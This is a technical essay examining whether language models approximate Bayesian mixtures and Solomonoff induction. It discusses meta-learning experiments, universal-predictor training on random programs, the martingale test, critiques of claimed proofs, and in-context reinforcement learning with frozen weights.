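Bigelow and colleagues take these sudden changes as evidence that the model selects one hypothesis at a time instead of averaging over many. In the mixture of alternation and a fair coin, the averaged probability that the pattern continues rises gradually from 5/9 to 17/18 over six symbols. A system that selects the most probable hypothesis would stay at 1/2 until alternation became more probable than the fair coin, after the fourth symbol, and then jump to 1. If the pattern then broke, this system would have given zero probability to the symbol that appeared, and its log loss would be infinite.

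But a Bayesian average can also change quickly. If alternation starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against a fair coin, its weight is only 11% after seven alternating symbols but 89% after thirteen. So ordinary Bayesian averaging can produce a curve that stays flat, rises steeply and levels off. To tell whether a model is doing something else, one would have to measure whether the rise is steeper than averaging allows.

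The same experiments also provide evidence about memorisation. When GPT-3.5 had to imitate a coin, it avoided long runs of heads or tails, as people do when they make up random sequences. When asked for exactly 50% tails, it mostly produced strict alternation. These sequences may be quite good predictions of what people write down, though they are poor predictions of real coin flips. The output contained thousands of different subsequences, most of them rare, so the model probably hadn't stored them all. But it repeated some long ones more often than a simple model of human habits would, so it may well have recited part of the output from memory.

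### Learning from more than labelled examples

Most of these tests use lists of inputs and outputs. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that such lists are a small part of in-context learning. They count a task as in-context learning whenever earlier parts of a sequence help to predict later ones. This covers following instructions, continuing a series of measurements, and working out that "it" means the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." They cite one study in which a model learned later tasks in a prompt faster than earlier ones, and another in which maths problems without solutions improved a model's answers. Recognition most easily explains the maths result, since the model had no solutions to learn from.

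On this definition, language models obviously learn from their prompts, but so does an induction head that copies a surname, or a table of counts compiled from the prompt. The definition is therefore too broad to distinguish between a lookup table built from the context and something closer to Solomonoff induction. It is still useful because it draws attention to how a model uses what it has read. Lampinen and colleagues want tests to vary what a model must learn, how the prompt presents it, and how the model must apply it.

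*CL-bench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model learns from its prompt than lists of labelled reviews do. It has 500 contexts with new material, such as unfamiliar systems of rules, procedures and experimental data. Its 1,899 tasks can be solved only by using that material, so the prompt has to supply far more than a few bits of information. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks.

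GPT-5.1 could have learned a good deal from the other contexts and still received that score. The benchmark has 31,607 grading criteria, or about 17 per task. If a task counts as solved only when the answer meets all of them, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers itself, although *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports that it agrees with human graders and with other models more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can learn from a long and unfamiliar document.

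## Comparing a model with exact Bayesian and universal prediction

Language models often improve as they read examples. To judge how well they learn, we can compare them with an ideal learner given the same examples. For some sources of data, we can calculate the ideal learner's predictions exactly, so experiments can measure in bits how far a network's predictions are from them.

### Why log loss rewards Bayesian prediction

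Suppose a factory makes coins whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. We toss one coin a few hundred times, adjust a network's weights to improve its predictions of the tosses, and then repeat with a new coin. No fixed prediction suits every coin, so the network can do well only by using earlier tosses of the same coin. Researchers call this memory-based meta-learning. Training changes the weights across many coins, but the network adapts to each new coin through its memory or context.

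Now consider all the moments in training when a coin has just produced 7 heads in 10 tosses. These coins have different biases, but on average the next toss comes up heads in 8 cases out of 12. This is the average bias of the coins that could have produced the record, weighted by how likely each was to produce it:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^7(1-p)^3\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^7(1-p)^3\,dp}=\frac{8}{12}.$$

If the network gives heads a probability of q at these moments, its average loss is −(2/3) log<sub>2</sub> q − (1/3) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − q) bits. The loss has its only minimum at q = 2/3. Predicting 7/10, the share of heads so far, raises the loss by 0.004 bits above that minimum, and predicting 1/2 raises it by 0.08.

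The same reasoning works for any collection of tasks. Let w<sub>ν</sub> be the share of training sequences that come from task ν, and let ξ be the Bayesian mixture that uses these shares as its prior. The average total loss of any other predictor ρ over n symbols is then higher than the mixture's by

$$\mathcal L_n(\rho)-\mathcal L_n(\xi)=\sum_{x_{1:n}}\xi(x_{1:n})\,\log_2\frac{\xi(x_{1:n})}{\rho(x_{1:n})}.$$

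The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from ξ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ gives every string the same probability as ξ, so the Bayesian mixture is the only optimum. The training data supply the prior, so nobody has to write one down, and nobody has to program an update rule. For example, if 90% of the factory's coins were fair and the rest were as before, the best prediction after 7 heads in 10 tosses would be 51% instead of 67%.

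This result concerns a network's outputs, not how it computes them. There are only 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, so a lookup table with a row for each could also learn the ideal predictions. For 256 tosses, the table would need about 10<sup>77</sup> rows, while a procedure that counts heads and tails needs to store only two numbers.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* gives three conditions for a real network to match the mixture. The network needs enough capacity to represent it, training has to find the right weights, and the test data have to come from the training distribution. To see why the test data matter, suppose the factory makes only coins with a bias between 0.4 and 0.6, and we show the network 30 heads in a row. The exact mixture will still give heads a probability of at most 60%, but the network could give any probability, because such a run occurs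 at most about once in 4.5 million coins and so has almost no effect on the training loss.

It is hard to tell whether a language model meets this last condition, because nobody has a good definition of a "task" for internet text. When a model does well on an unfamiliar prompt, its training text may have been broad enough to cover the task, or the network's design may favour the right kind of generalisation. The 2026 review leaves open which explanation is correct.

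### Sources for which we can compute the ideal

In 2020, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues ran the coin experiment with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and has a fixed-size memory. According to the 2026 review, the networks' predictions matched the exact Bayesian ones on new coins. Their internal states also corresponded to the counts of heads and tails that an exact predictor keeps.

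Counting is no longer enough if someone may secretly replace the coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 20 times in a row and then tails several times. The table compares the probability of heads under two predictors. The first only counts, while the second is a mixture that also includes the possibility that the coin was replaced after toss 20, with a prior probability of 1/1,000.

| Tails after the 20 heads | Counting only | Allowing for a new coin |
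|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 88% | 83% |
| 3 | 84% | 62% |
| 4 | 81% | 35% |
| 5 | 78% | 20% |

A complete solution has to consider that a switch could occur at any position, and that a sequence could contain several. Exact algorithms exist for some rules about when switches occur. In 2023, Tim Genewein and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on such sequences. Over 256 symbols, the networks' total loss differed from the exact algorithm's by about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits). The networks also revised their predictions sharply after a switch, as the exact algorithm does.

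The networks also learned the prior. Networks trained on one rule for when switches occur did worse on sequences that followed another rule, as did the exact algorithm for the first rule. A general tendency to weight recent symbols more heavily wouldn't explain why the networks matched the algorithm so closely, even in its mistakes.

*Learning Universal Predictors* tests networks on sources for which context-tree weighting is the ideal predictor. The DeepMind researchers drew random suffix trees up to 24 levels deep, generated binary sequences from them, and trained five kinds of network in three sizes each. They measured regret, the number of bits a predictor loses beyond those lost by a predictor that knows the tree. Larger networks had lower regret. On 6,000 new sequences, the largest transformers and LSTMs did as well as context-tree weighting. In the example the researchers plot, the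 transformer's predictions nearly match the ideal ones at every step.

The transformer can't have done this by storing sequences. It trained on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols, while the number of possible sequences has 78 digits. It also can't have kept a separate weight for each hypothesis, because the number of suffix trees up to 24 levels deep has nearly three million digits. The result is strong evidence for the procedure claim, at least for networks trained only on such sequences. These networks learned a method for combining hypotheses that works on new data.

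The transformers matched context-tree weighting only on sequences as long as those in training, and failed on longer ones. Context-tree weighting is itself only an average of small lookup tables and includes far fewer hypotheses than Solomonoff induction.

### Training on the outputs of random programs

Nobody can compute the universal distribution M, but it is easy to sample from by giving a universal machine coin flips as its program and recording the output. If a network trains on such samples, Solomonoff induction is the predictor with the lowest possible average loss.

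Some random programs run forever, so the researchers stopped each one after 1,000 steps. They also gave each program 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. With these limits, the optimum is a computable approximation to M. It gets closer to M as the limits on steps, program length and output length rise, but Putnam's argument still applies to it under any fixed limits.

Their machine, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one from a cell, jump backwards or forwards to make loops, and print a cell's contents. A program of a few instructions can print the same symbol forever, and most random programs do nothing more interesting. The researchers therefore wanted to sample useful programs more often while keeping the connection with Solomonoff induction.

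They prove that this is possible. Let Q be any way of assigning probabilities to programs, and replace the usual weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> with Q(q):

$$M^Q_U(x)=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x\ast}Q(q).$$

Sampling programs from Q still gives a universal distribution if Q is computable, gives every finite program a positive probability, and gives the first n symbols of any program a probability that shrinks to zero as n grows. This is because changing the odds has the same effect as changing the machine. If Q chooses an instruction half the time, we can build a machine on which that instruction takes one bit to write. Coin flips on the new machine then produce the same distribution of outputs as Q does on the old one. In BrainPhoque, a better choice of Q raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

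The theorem preserves the guarantee in the long run, but changing the machine can add a lot of loss on short sequences. If Q gives a program a probability of 2<sup>−1,000</sup> and nothing simpler predicts as well, the network may incur up to 1,000 extra bits of loss before it learns what that program does. So the bias in Q can matter more than universality for data of realistic length.

The 2026 review suggests that this theorem may be the strongest justification for training language models on internet text, which it views as a very biased sample from a roughly universal distribution. However, the theorem requires every program to have some chance of being sampled, and the review acknowledges that no collection of human writing covers the outputs of all programs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the ideal predictor for internet text is universal. Internet text is still more relevant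 to people than the output of random programs, because people wrote it about things that matter to them, whereas a random program is extremely unlikely to print anything like a recipe or a contract.

The researchers compared their trained networks with an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction, which loses at most 40 bits on the output of a 40-bit program. To set the limit, they removed useless instructions from each sampled program and used its remaining length. All the networks had a lower average loss than the limit, even though they saw only the programs' outputs. But the limit is loose, because a much shorter program may print the same output, and M adds up the weights of all the programs that do. A network can therefore beat the limit and still be far from M.

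The researchers also tested the networks on other kinds of data. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, the transformers became slightly more accurate than a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability. On sequences from random suffix trees, the LSTMs benefited most. This shows that training on random programs taught the networks something general, but a uniform guess is easy to beat, and counting symbols would also beat it on many sources. The researchers say they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

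Another way to get richer training data is to run computations on the results of earlier computations. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) passes random noise through a randomly chosen machine, which makes the data more useful for training. Passing the output through another random machine can enrich it further. The paper proves that under certain conditions each round brings the data closer to the universal distribution, though the process isn't guaranteed to reach it. One of the available machines copies its input, so a new round can add patterns without excluding those from earlier rounds. Training of this kind reportedly also helps networks predict ordinary text afterwards, so it may have uses beyond approximating M.

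### Why a small average gap isn't enough

Real training stops before it reaches the optimum. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much of the ideal's guarantee is left when a predictor's average total loss is η bits above the mixture's. If we average over tasks as often as they occur in training, the damage is small, and the extra squared error is at most proportional to η. The result for a single task μ is much weaker. If S(μ, ρ) is the predictor's expected squared error on this task, added up over the whole sequence, then

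$$S(\mu,\rho)\le\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The exact mixture's bound contains only the logarithm. Suppose η is 0.01 bits. For a task that makes up a thousandth of the training data, both terms in the brackets are about 10, so the imperfect training roughly doubles the bound. For a task that makes up a millionth, the logarithm is only about 20, but the other term is 10,000.

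Li and Teng show that errors this large can occur. Suppose a task always produces the same long string, and the string's opening symbols appear in only one training sequence in a million. If the predictor is changed to treat the 10,000 symbols after this opening as coin tosses, its loss rises by at most 10,000 bits on one sequence in a million, so its average loss per sequence rises by at most 0.01 bits. But on this task, it now predicts 10,000 symbols in a row at chance.

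For Solomonoff induction, a source whose shortest program has K bits has a prior of about 2<sup>−K</sup>, so the extra error can grow in proportion to η2<sup>K</sup>. Errors of this size are possible for infinitely many computable sources. A network can therefore be very close to Solomonoff induction on average without being universal, meaning that it learns every computable source with a total error roughly proportional to K. Such a network behaves like the ideal on common tasks but may fail on rare ones, as a lookup table does when it has no matching entry.

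The problem is milder if people don't use the network for tasks that were very rare in training. If no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the average error is at most on the order of log C + Cη. With C = 100 and η = 0.01, these terms are about 7 and 1. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add artificial examples of important but rare tasks. It also suggests why a language model might do well on large benchmarks and badly on an unusual problem that is no harder.

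### Testing language models on program outputs

The networks described so far all trained on the kind of data they were meant to predict. An informal experiment from June 2025 instead tested whether models trained only on text can predict the outputs of random programs. It used several sizes of GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, without further training.

The test data were 10,000 binary sequences from a version of DeepMind's program sampler. The models received them as zeros and ones separated by commas, and the experimenter rescaled the probabilities of the two digits to add up to 1. Writing the digits as words didn't help. The experimenter compared the models mainly with a transformer trained on the outputs of random programs and with a set of Markov models, which predict from the last few symbols using counts from 10,000 other samples.

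The specially trained transformer had the lowest average loss by a small margin. Every GPT-2 model did far better than the Markov models, which hardly improved when they could use more symbols of context. Larger GPT-2 models weren't consistently better than smaller ones, though they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences.

The small gap between GPT-2 and the specially trained transformer is less impressive because that transformer was trained for only 52,000 steps, compared with DeepMind's 500,000. Its loss had almost stopped falling by then, but it predicted poorly at late positions, which few samples were long enough to reach. The experimenter concluded that GPT-2 predicts these sequences reasonably well, but was unsure whether it approximates Solomonoff induction or does something else that happens to work.

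The "something else" could be simple copying. Random programs mostly print simple outputs, and an induction head can continue any pattern that repeats. If the Markov models' counts stayed fixed during the test, they couldn't copy this way, because they would predict the average of many programs instead of adapting to the current one. A better test would use outputs that are easy to compute but don't repeat, and would compare GPT-2 with context-tree weighting that learns from scratch on each sequence.

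Another explanation is that the resemblance to Solomonoff induction may arise merely because a model expresses its guesses about a pattern in some flexible internal language. Suppose a guess consists of 30 switches. A simple pattern that fixes only 10 of them matches one setting in 1,024, while a more complex pattern that fixes 20 matches about one in a million. Even a model that tried random settings until one fitted the data would therefore favour simple patterns exponentially. On this account, GPT-2's success would show that its internal language is expressive, not that it searches through hypotheses cleverly.

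Under this explanation, the resemblance in predictions remains. Trying random programs until one matches the data draws a sample from the Bayesian posterior, and the average prediction over many such samples is exactly the mixture's. But even if a model's predictions are close to M, we can't infer from that how the model arrived at them.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, conclude from tests of newer models that language models do not estimate Solomonoff induction. They tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights, on streams of digits from a fixed class of 177,591 programs, and compared each model with a simple rule that predicts the next symbol from how often each symbol has appeared so far. A Bayesian mixture that gives this rule a prior of 1/10 loses at most log<sub>2</sub>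 10 ≈ 3.32 bits more than the rule on any sequence.

No model stayed within this limit. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the counting rule, the median 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits. Over 256 symbols, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

How damaging this is depends on the choice of 1/10 as the prior. On an ordinary reference machine, Solomonoff induction might give the counting rule a prior of 1/1,000 or less, and then it would not be guaranteed to pass the same test. One would expect a gap that stays between 7 and 13 bits from a mixture that gives the rule a prior between about 1/100 and 1/8,000. The models that kept falling behind are better evidence for Zenil and colleagues, because a mixture that includes the counting rule cannot keep falling behind indefinitely.

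Some of the loss came from the format, because the models gave probability to continuations that none of the programs can produce, including symbols outside the alphabet. Rescaling the probabilities removed this source of loss in the GPT-2 experiment, which may be part of why the two tests support different conclusions. It is fair to count this loss, since an ideal predictor would soon learn that only certain digits occur, but it is a poor measure of how well a model infers programs. The models also ran with compressed weights, in some cases with fewer than 2 bits per weight, which can make predictions worse.

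Zenil and colleagues also argue that predicting the next token can't by itself produce Solomonoff induction, because this training fits whatever probabilities the data have and doesn't weight programs by length. The meta-learning result supports their argument for ordinary text. The optimal predictor is a mixture weighted by program length when the training data are generated by random programs, but for web pages the weights depend on how common each kind of page is, and common pages need not come from short programs.

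### A claimed proof that language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to have proved the connection for language models in general. Their construction uses arithmetic coding, which compresses a text x to about −log<sub>2</sub> P(x) bits if the language model gives it the probability P(x). The compressed text and the model together make a program that prints x. The program also contains a random seed s, which determines how the model continues the text. If f̄(x, s) is this program, then adding up the weights for all seeds gives

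$$\bar M(x)=\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}2^{-\ell(\bar f(x,s))}.$$

M sums over all programs whose output starts with x, and M̄ sums over only some of them, so M̄(x) can't be greater than M(x). As training lowers the model's loss on x, the compressed text gets shorter and M̄(x) rises.

Wan and Mei conclude that M̄ approaches M as the loss falls, but this doesn't follow, because M̄ could rise for a long time and still stop far below M. The program lengths also omit the language model itself, since Wan and Mei build its weights into the reference machine. For a model the size of Chinchilla, this removes about 1.1 trillion bits from every program. A lookup table or any other computable predictor could be built into the machine in the same way. If we replace the language model with a rule that treats every bit as a fair coin toss, the sum over its programs is also a lower bound on M, but the rule doesn't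 approximate Solomonoff induction.

Their theorem about prediction says that, for any next token a after a long context x of t tokens,

$$M(a\mid x)\approx\bar M(a\mid x)\approx\frac14\Bigl(\frac{t}{t+1}\Bigr)^2 P(a\mid x).$$

The step from M̄ to P is a code-length calculation. The factor in front of P is the same for every token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This leaves the language model's own prediction, as expected, because M̄ was made from that model's predictions.

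The claim about Solomonoff induction depends entirely on the step from M to M̄, which has no proof. Even if M̄ is never greater than M, the two can make opposite predictions. Suppose M gives the string x a probability of 0.5, x followed by 0 a probability of 0.4, and x followed by 1 a probability of 0.1. Let M̄ give the same strings 0.01, 0.002 and 0.008. Then M predicts a 0 with 80% probability, while M̄ predicts a 1 with 80% probability. Zenil and colleagues note that a later version of the argument relies openly on the assumption that the constructed prior is already close to Solomonoff's. This assumption makes the conclusion reasonable, but it includes most of what needed to be proved.

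In the rest of the theory, Wan and Mei reinterpret known facts. They treat Solomonoff's convergence bound as if it held for language models, then use it to explain why examples in a prompt help and why larger models predict better. These explanations might be right, but many other accounts of learning also imply that more examples and more capacity help.

They derive one practical prediction, which is that a prompt should contain the examples on which the model is least confident of the correct answer. They tested this with four models of 3 to 8 billion weights on detecting spam and classifying emotions and news topics. Choosing low-confidence examples gave higher accuracy than choosing high-confidence ones in all 12 comparisons. The median gain was about 2 percentage points, with a range from 0.1 points for one model on emotions to 13.5 for another on spam. Any learner that gains more from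 surprising examples would show this pattern, including one with a very narrow range of hypotheses. The reported results also don't include a comparison with randomly chosen examples, so part of the difference may come from high-confidence examples being unusually uninformative.

### A test that doesn't require the ideal predictions

Nobody can calculate the ideal mixture for internet text, but researchers can check for properties that Bayesian predictions must have whatever the prior. One such property applies to exchangeable data, in which the order of the observations makes no difference, as with tosses of a single coin. If a Bayesian predictor treats the data as exchangeable, it can't expect its own forecast to drift. Its forecast now has to equal the average of its forecasts after one more observation, weighted by how likely it thinks each observation is:

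$$P(x_{n+1}=a\mid x_{1:n})=\sum_b P(x_{n+1}=b\mid x_{1:n})\,P(x_{n+2}=a\mid x_{1:n},\,x_{n+1}=b).$$

The ideal coin predictor's current probability of heads equals the average of its possible probabilities after the next toss, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. This is called the martingale property. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the predictor gives heads a probability of 8/12, or about 67%. This rises to 9/13 if the next toss is heads and falls to 8/13 if it is tails. The weighted average is (8/12 × 9/13) + (4/12 × 8/13), which is 8/12 again. A second predictor might also start at 8/12 but move to 72% after heads and 66% after tails. By its own probabilities, its average forecast after the next toss is 70%, which is inconsistent with its current forecast of 67% if all the tosses come from the same coin.

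Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for this property and found systematic violations in leading models of the time. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the meta-learning result predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, which real models don't reach because their capacity, training data and optimisation are limited. On this reading, the violations are evidence of a gap between the models and the ideal, but don't contradict the theory.

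A model may also violate the martingale property because it allows for a change in the source, as an ideal predictor might. Any model that assigns probabilities one token at a time gives consistent probabilities to whole sequences, so the average of its forecasts after the next toss always equals the probability it now gives to heads on the toss after that. The martingale property also requires this average to equal its current probability of heads on the next toss, which need not hold if the source can change. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance before each new toss that someone replaces the coin. After the same 7 heads in 10 tosses of one coin, a Bayesian who knows this correctly gives heads a probability of 65% on toss 11 and 63.5% on toss 12, which violates the property.

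Web pages contain many lists whose order matters, so the ideal predictor for web text might also expect drift in a list of coin tosses. A violation therefore shows that a model doesn't treat the data in its prompt as exchangeable, but not whether the model is far from the Bayesian optimum for its training text. To test the latter, researchers would have to train a model on data with a known prior or make it very clear in the prompt that the order carries no information.

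The reply in the 2026 review also weakens the theory it defends. If every departure from Bayesian prediction counts as part of the gap, no result can refute the claim that language models are approximately Bayesian until someone says how large the gap may be. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, points out that the papers linking language models to Solomonoff induction don't establish such a limit for any model in use. A low loss on other text doesn't establish one either, because the gap is the difference between a model's loss and the ideal mixture's loss on the same training distribution. Part of the gap would remain even after perfect training, since a model with a finite context can't use text outside that context.

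## Testing whether learning continues as experience accumulates

Solomonoff induction and AIXI keep learning from everything they have seen, while a language model in use can no longer use whatever drops out of its context. For example, over a million tosses of a biased coin, a Bayesian predictor that uses every past toss loses roughly 10 bits more than a predictor that knows the bias from the start, and the next million tosses add only half a bit to that gap. If the Bayesian predictor uses only the latest 1,000 tosses, it loses about 720 bits more than the one that knows the bias over each million tosses. It could avoid nearly all of this loss by keeping running counts of heads and tails. Whether a model with fixed weights can keep learning therefore depends partly on where else it can store what it has learned.

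### The context, notes and the weights

An online learner updates its predictions after each observation and is scored on every prediction it makes. Continual learning is more demanding because the learner must also keep its earlier knowledge and build on it over long experience. A predictor that counts heads and tails learns online, but it has nothing to build on top of its counts. The 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, which most current AI systems don't have by default.

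A system based on a language model can keep what it learns in three places.

| | Context | External notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text the model reads | Files or a database outside the model | The numbers inside the network |
| Room | Up to the context length | Almost unlimited | About 3.6 bits per weight |
| Use | The model can attend to all of it | The model has to find a note and copy it into the context | It affects every prediction |
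| Loss | The text drops out, or the conversation ends | The model writes too little down, or can't find the note | Later training overwrites it |

The context holds far less information than the weights can. A million tokens of English contain about 3 million bits, and 70 billion weights can hold about 84,000 times as much.

Notes can hold a lot of information, and models can learn to write better ones. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train one model to watch another play text games and then write instructions for the player's future attempts. The instructions improved play on most of the kinds of game that the writing model hadn't trained on. But notes work best for knowledge that is easy to put into words, and less well for skills like playing the saxophone. Users of coding assistants also report that after the assistant summarizes a long session, it sometimes undoes an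 earlier improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

### Whether a text predictor must contain a learner

In 2020, people working on AI safety debated whether training can produce a second learner inside the network that keeps learning after the weights are fixed. One side argued that it must, because training changes the weights only after the network has acted. If the right action depends on something that only becomes clear during the task, the network itself has to infer it. Predicting text is such a task, since a prompt can define a new term and then use it. The other side thought "learning" was too grand a word for this, since nobody says a network that plays Pong is learning when it tracks the position of the ball.

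In a simple gambling game, one of two slot machines pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and each new game assigns these odds at random. A player who ignores the results wins 50% of the time. A player who stays after a win and switches after a loss uses only the latest result, and wins 68% of the time from the second pull onwards without improving further. A player who bases each choice on all the results so far keeps improving, and approaches 80%. To show that a network learns in this more interesting sense, experimenters have to show that its performance keeps rising as it sees more results.

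The debate also covered whether a transformer needs a memory of its own. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one step to the next, while a transformer works only from the text so far. In principle this makes little difference, because a large enough transformer can recompute from the text whatever the hidden state would have contained. An exception arises when the network makes random choices. Suppose it must pick a secret number, announce a scrambled version that is practically impossible to unscramble, and later reveal the number. A recurrent network can hold the number in its state. A transformer can't recover the number from its announcement, so it must also write the number in a private part of its context.

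### Improving over several tasks in one prompt

In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) tested whether a frozen model gets better at learning as it works through a series of tasks. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 five "machines" in a row. Each machine turned an input x into an output y by a different linear rule with a little noise. For each of five inputs per machine, the model had to predict the output before being shown it. The rules all had intercepts close to −100 and their slopes averaged −2, which made the test harder because the model was initially strongly biased toward predicting positive, rising functions.

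On average, the model's squared error fell as it saw more pairs from a machine and, less strongly, from one machine to the next. After two machines, it already predicted decreasing, negative functions, and after three it predicted intercepts near −100. A Bayesian mixture with uncertainty about its own prior would do the same. The model had only a modest amount to learn, mainly a typical slope and intercept.

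The second test was closer to AIXI's situation, because the model's choices determined what data it received. In each of five casinos, it made ten pulls on a new pair of slot machines. Coda-Forno and colleagues measured regret, the points it lost by not always using the better machine. Regret fell over the first four pulls in a casino and then levelled off. It also fell from one casino to the next, but this effect was much weaker. After four casinos, the model did as well as a rule that always picks the machine with the higher estimated payout. Its estimate of the average reward dropped from 545 points before the first casino to 6.5 by the end, close to the true average of zero.

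These experiments show online learning over 25 pairs and 50 pulls, which is too short to count as continual learning. Three smaller GPT-3 models, Falcon-40B and Llama 2 didn't improve from one linear machine to the next, though MPT-30B did. On 42 real datasets, most of the gain came from a better first guess, because the model had learned what range of values to expect. On science and mathematics questions, examples from other subjects raised accuracy by 22.4% to 55.1% when the model had no examples from the subject being tested, but they may mostly have taught it how to format an answer.

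### Learning by trial and error with frozen weights

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers specifically to improve by trial and error. They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and recorded everything they did, from their first poor attempts to good play. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. Because the recorded play improves over time, predicting it well requires predicting the improvement. They then froze the transformer's weights and had it attempt new tasks, with its own recent attempts as context.

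In the simplest task, Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. In a harder version, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 combinations of key and door locations. The training records covered fewer than 2,000 of them, but the transformer still became nearly optimal on combinations it had mostly never seen. The transformer needed a context covering two to four attempts to learn a nearly optimal strategy. A transformer trained only on expert play failed to improve in most settings.

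*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* objects that these tasks are so alike that they hardly count as different. In Dark Room, the transformer only has to find out which of 81 squares contains the goal, which takes 6.3 bits. It can do this by going back to the place where an earlier attempt earned a reward, or wandering around if none did. The expert records didn't help it learn this rule because experts nearly always reach the goal, so their records don't show how to respond to failure. According to the essay, it would be strong evidence if an agent trained only on Dark Room then learned a task with a different structure, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

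One test in Laskin and colleagues does change the tasks between training and use. A transformer chose among ten slot machines, and the best machine was usually odd-numbered in training but even-numbered in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it hadn't simply learned to prefer odd numbers. But a rule of staying with the machine that pays would also explain this result, and identifying one machine out of ten takes only 3.3 bits of information.

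The transformer often improved faster than the algorithm it imitated, but this is weak evidence of better learning, because someone who has watched a friend find the way out of a maze can also get out faster than the friend did. A better experiment would cut off the training records while the original algorithm was still mediocre, then check whether the transformer comes to perform better than anything in the records. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) still uses the easier design, training on 80 goals and testing on 20 others in the same environment.

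Two projects have tried to answer the objection with more varied tasks. In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) randomly scrambled the observations in their training data so that a few environments looked like many. They then tested the frozen agent on robotic control problems that weren't in the training data, such as balancing a pole on a cart. This is the right kind of test, but Kirsch (2023) calls the results "early" in his slides.

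Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRL*, generated 584,000 random tasks. Each has between 16 and 128 states and five possible actions, with random tables that determine where each action leads and what reward it brings. Specifying the best action in each of 128 states can take nearly 300 bits, compared with 6.3 bits for Dark Room. Training histories were between 8,000 and about a million steps long. At every step, the network had to predict the action that an expert with full knowledge of the task would take. Its log loss is lowest when it gives each action the probability that it is the best one, given the history so far. Sampling actions from these probabilities is close to Thompson sampling, the exploration method that also helps AIXI.

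With its weights fixed, the network then learned to play games it had never trained on, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling through the ice. Wang and colleagues found that a network trained on few tasks quickly recognised familiar ones but often failed on new ones. Training on many tasks let the network handle new ones, but it needed more experience of each task.

OmniRL is good evidence that a network with fixed weights can keep learning over long experience, but it is less direct evidence about language models. *ICR-RL* (2025) points out that OmniRL works only with discrete states and actions and needs an enormous amount of specialised training. The version that Wang and colleagues mainly tested also isn't a standard transformer, because it carries a memory of fixed size from step to step. The nearest result for a language model comes from Llama 3.1. After reinforcement learning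 on the same frozen-lake game, it could adapt to unfamiliar maps, including maps that changed during play, though it had already trained on the game.

### What a frozen network would have to simulate

According to a more general argument, imitation can't teach a frozen network to keep learning in any deep sense, however varied its training tasks. Suppose a small network learns the video game Breakout from scratch, updating its weights a million times before it plays well. A transformer learns to predict the small network's moves at every stage. We then freeze the transformer, show it a beginner's moves, and let it continue. The question is whether it will become an expert and then find strategies it never saw.

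Solomonoff induction would learn to predict the small network as it trains, because one of its hypotheses is the network's own program, including the rule that changes the weights. With enough data, Solomonoff induction's predictions converge to that program's. A transformer can represent only what its layers can compute. To continue exactly as the small network would, it has to work out how each update changes the small network's weights. Each update depends on the ones before it, so the transformer can't compute them all in parallel. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and if each update takes at least one layer, as in the gradient-descent construction for fitting a line, a single pass can follow at most 96 of the small network's million updates.

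The transformer could write down its progress, but this would be slow. Writing out a network with a million 16-bit weights just once would take about a million tokens, since each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits. Supporters of the argument conclude that the only practical way to find out what a million steps of learning produce is to run them on real weights. They accept that a frozen model can imitate very short stretches of learning.

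The argument can be tested by training a model on text without linear algebra, or anything that depends on it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. If the argument is right, the model won't be able to solve hard problems that go beyond the books. To make sense of a sentence about eigenvectors, it has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. It must rebuild this understanding every time it produces a token. A student needs months to learn the subject, but her brain changes as she learns, so the early chapters become easy.

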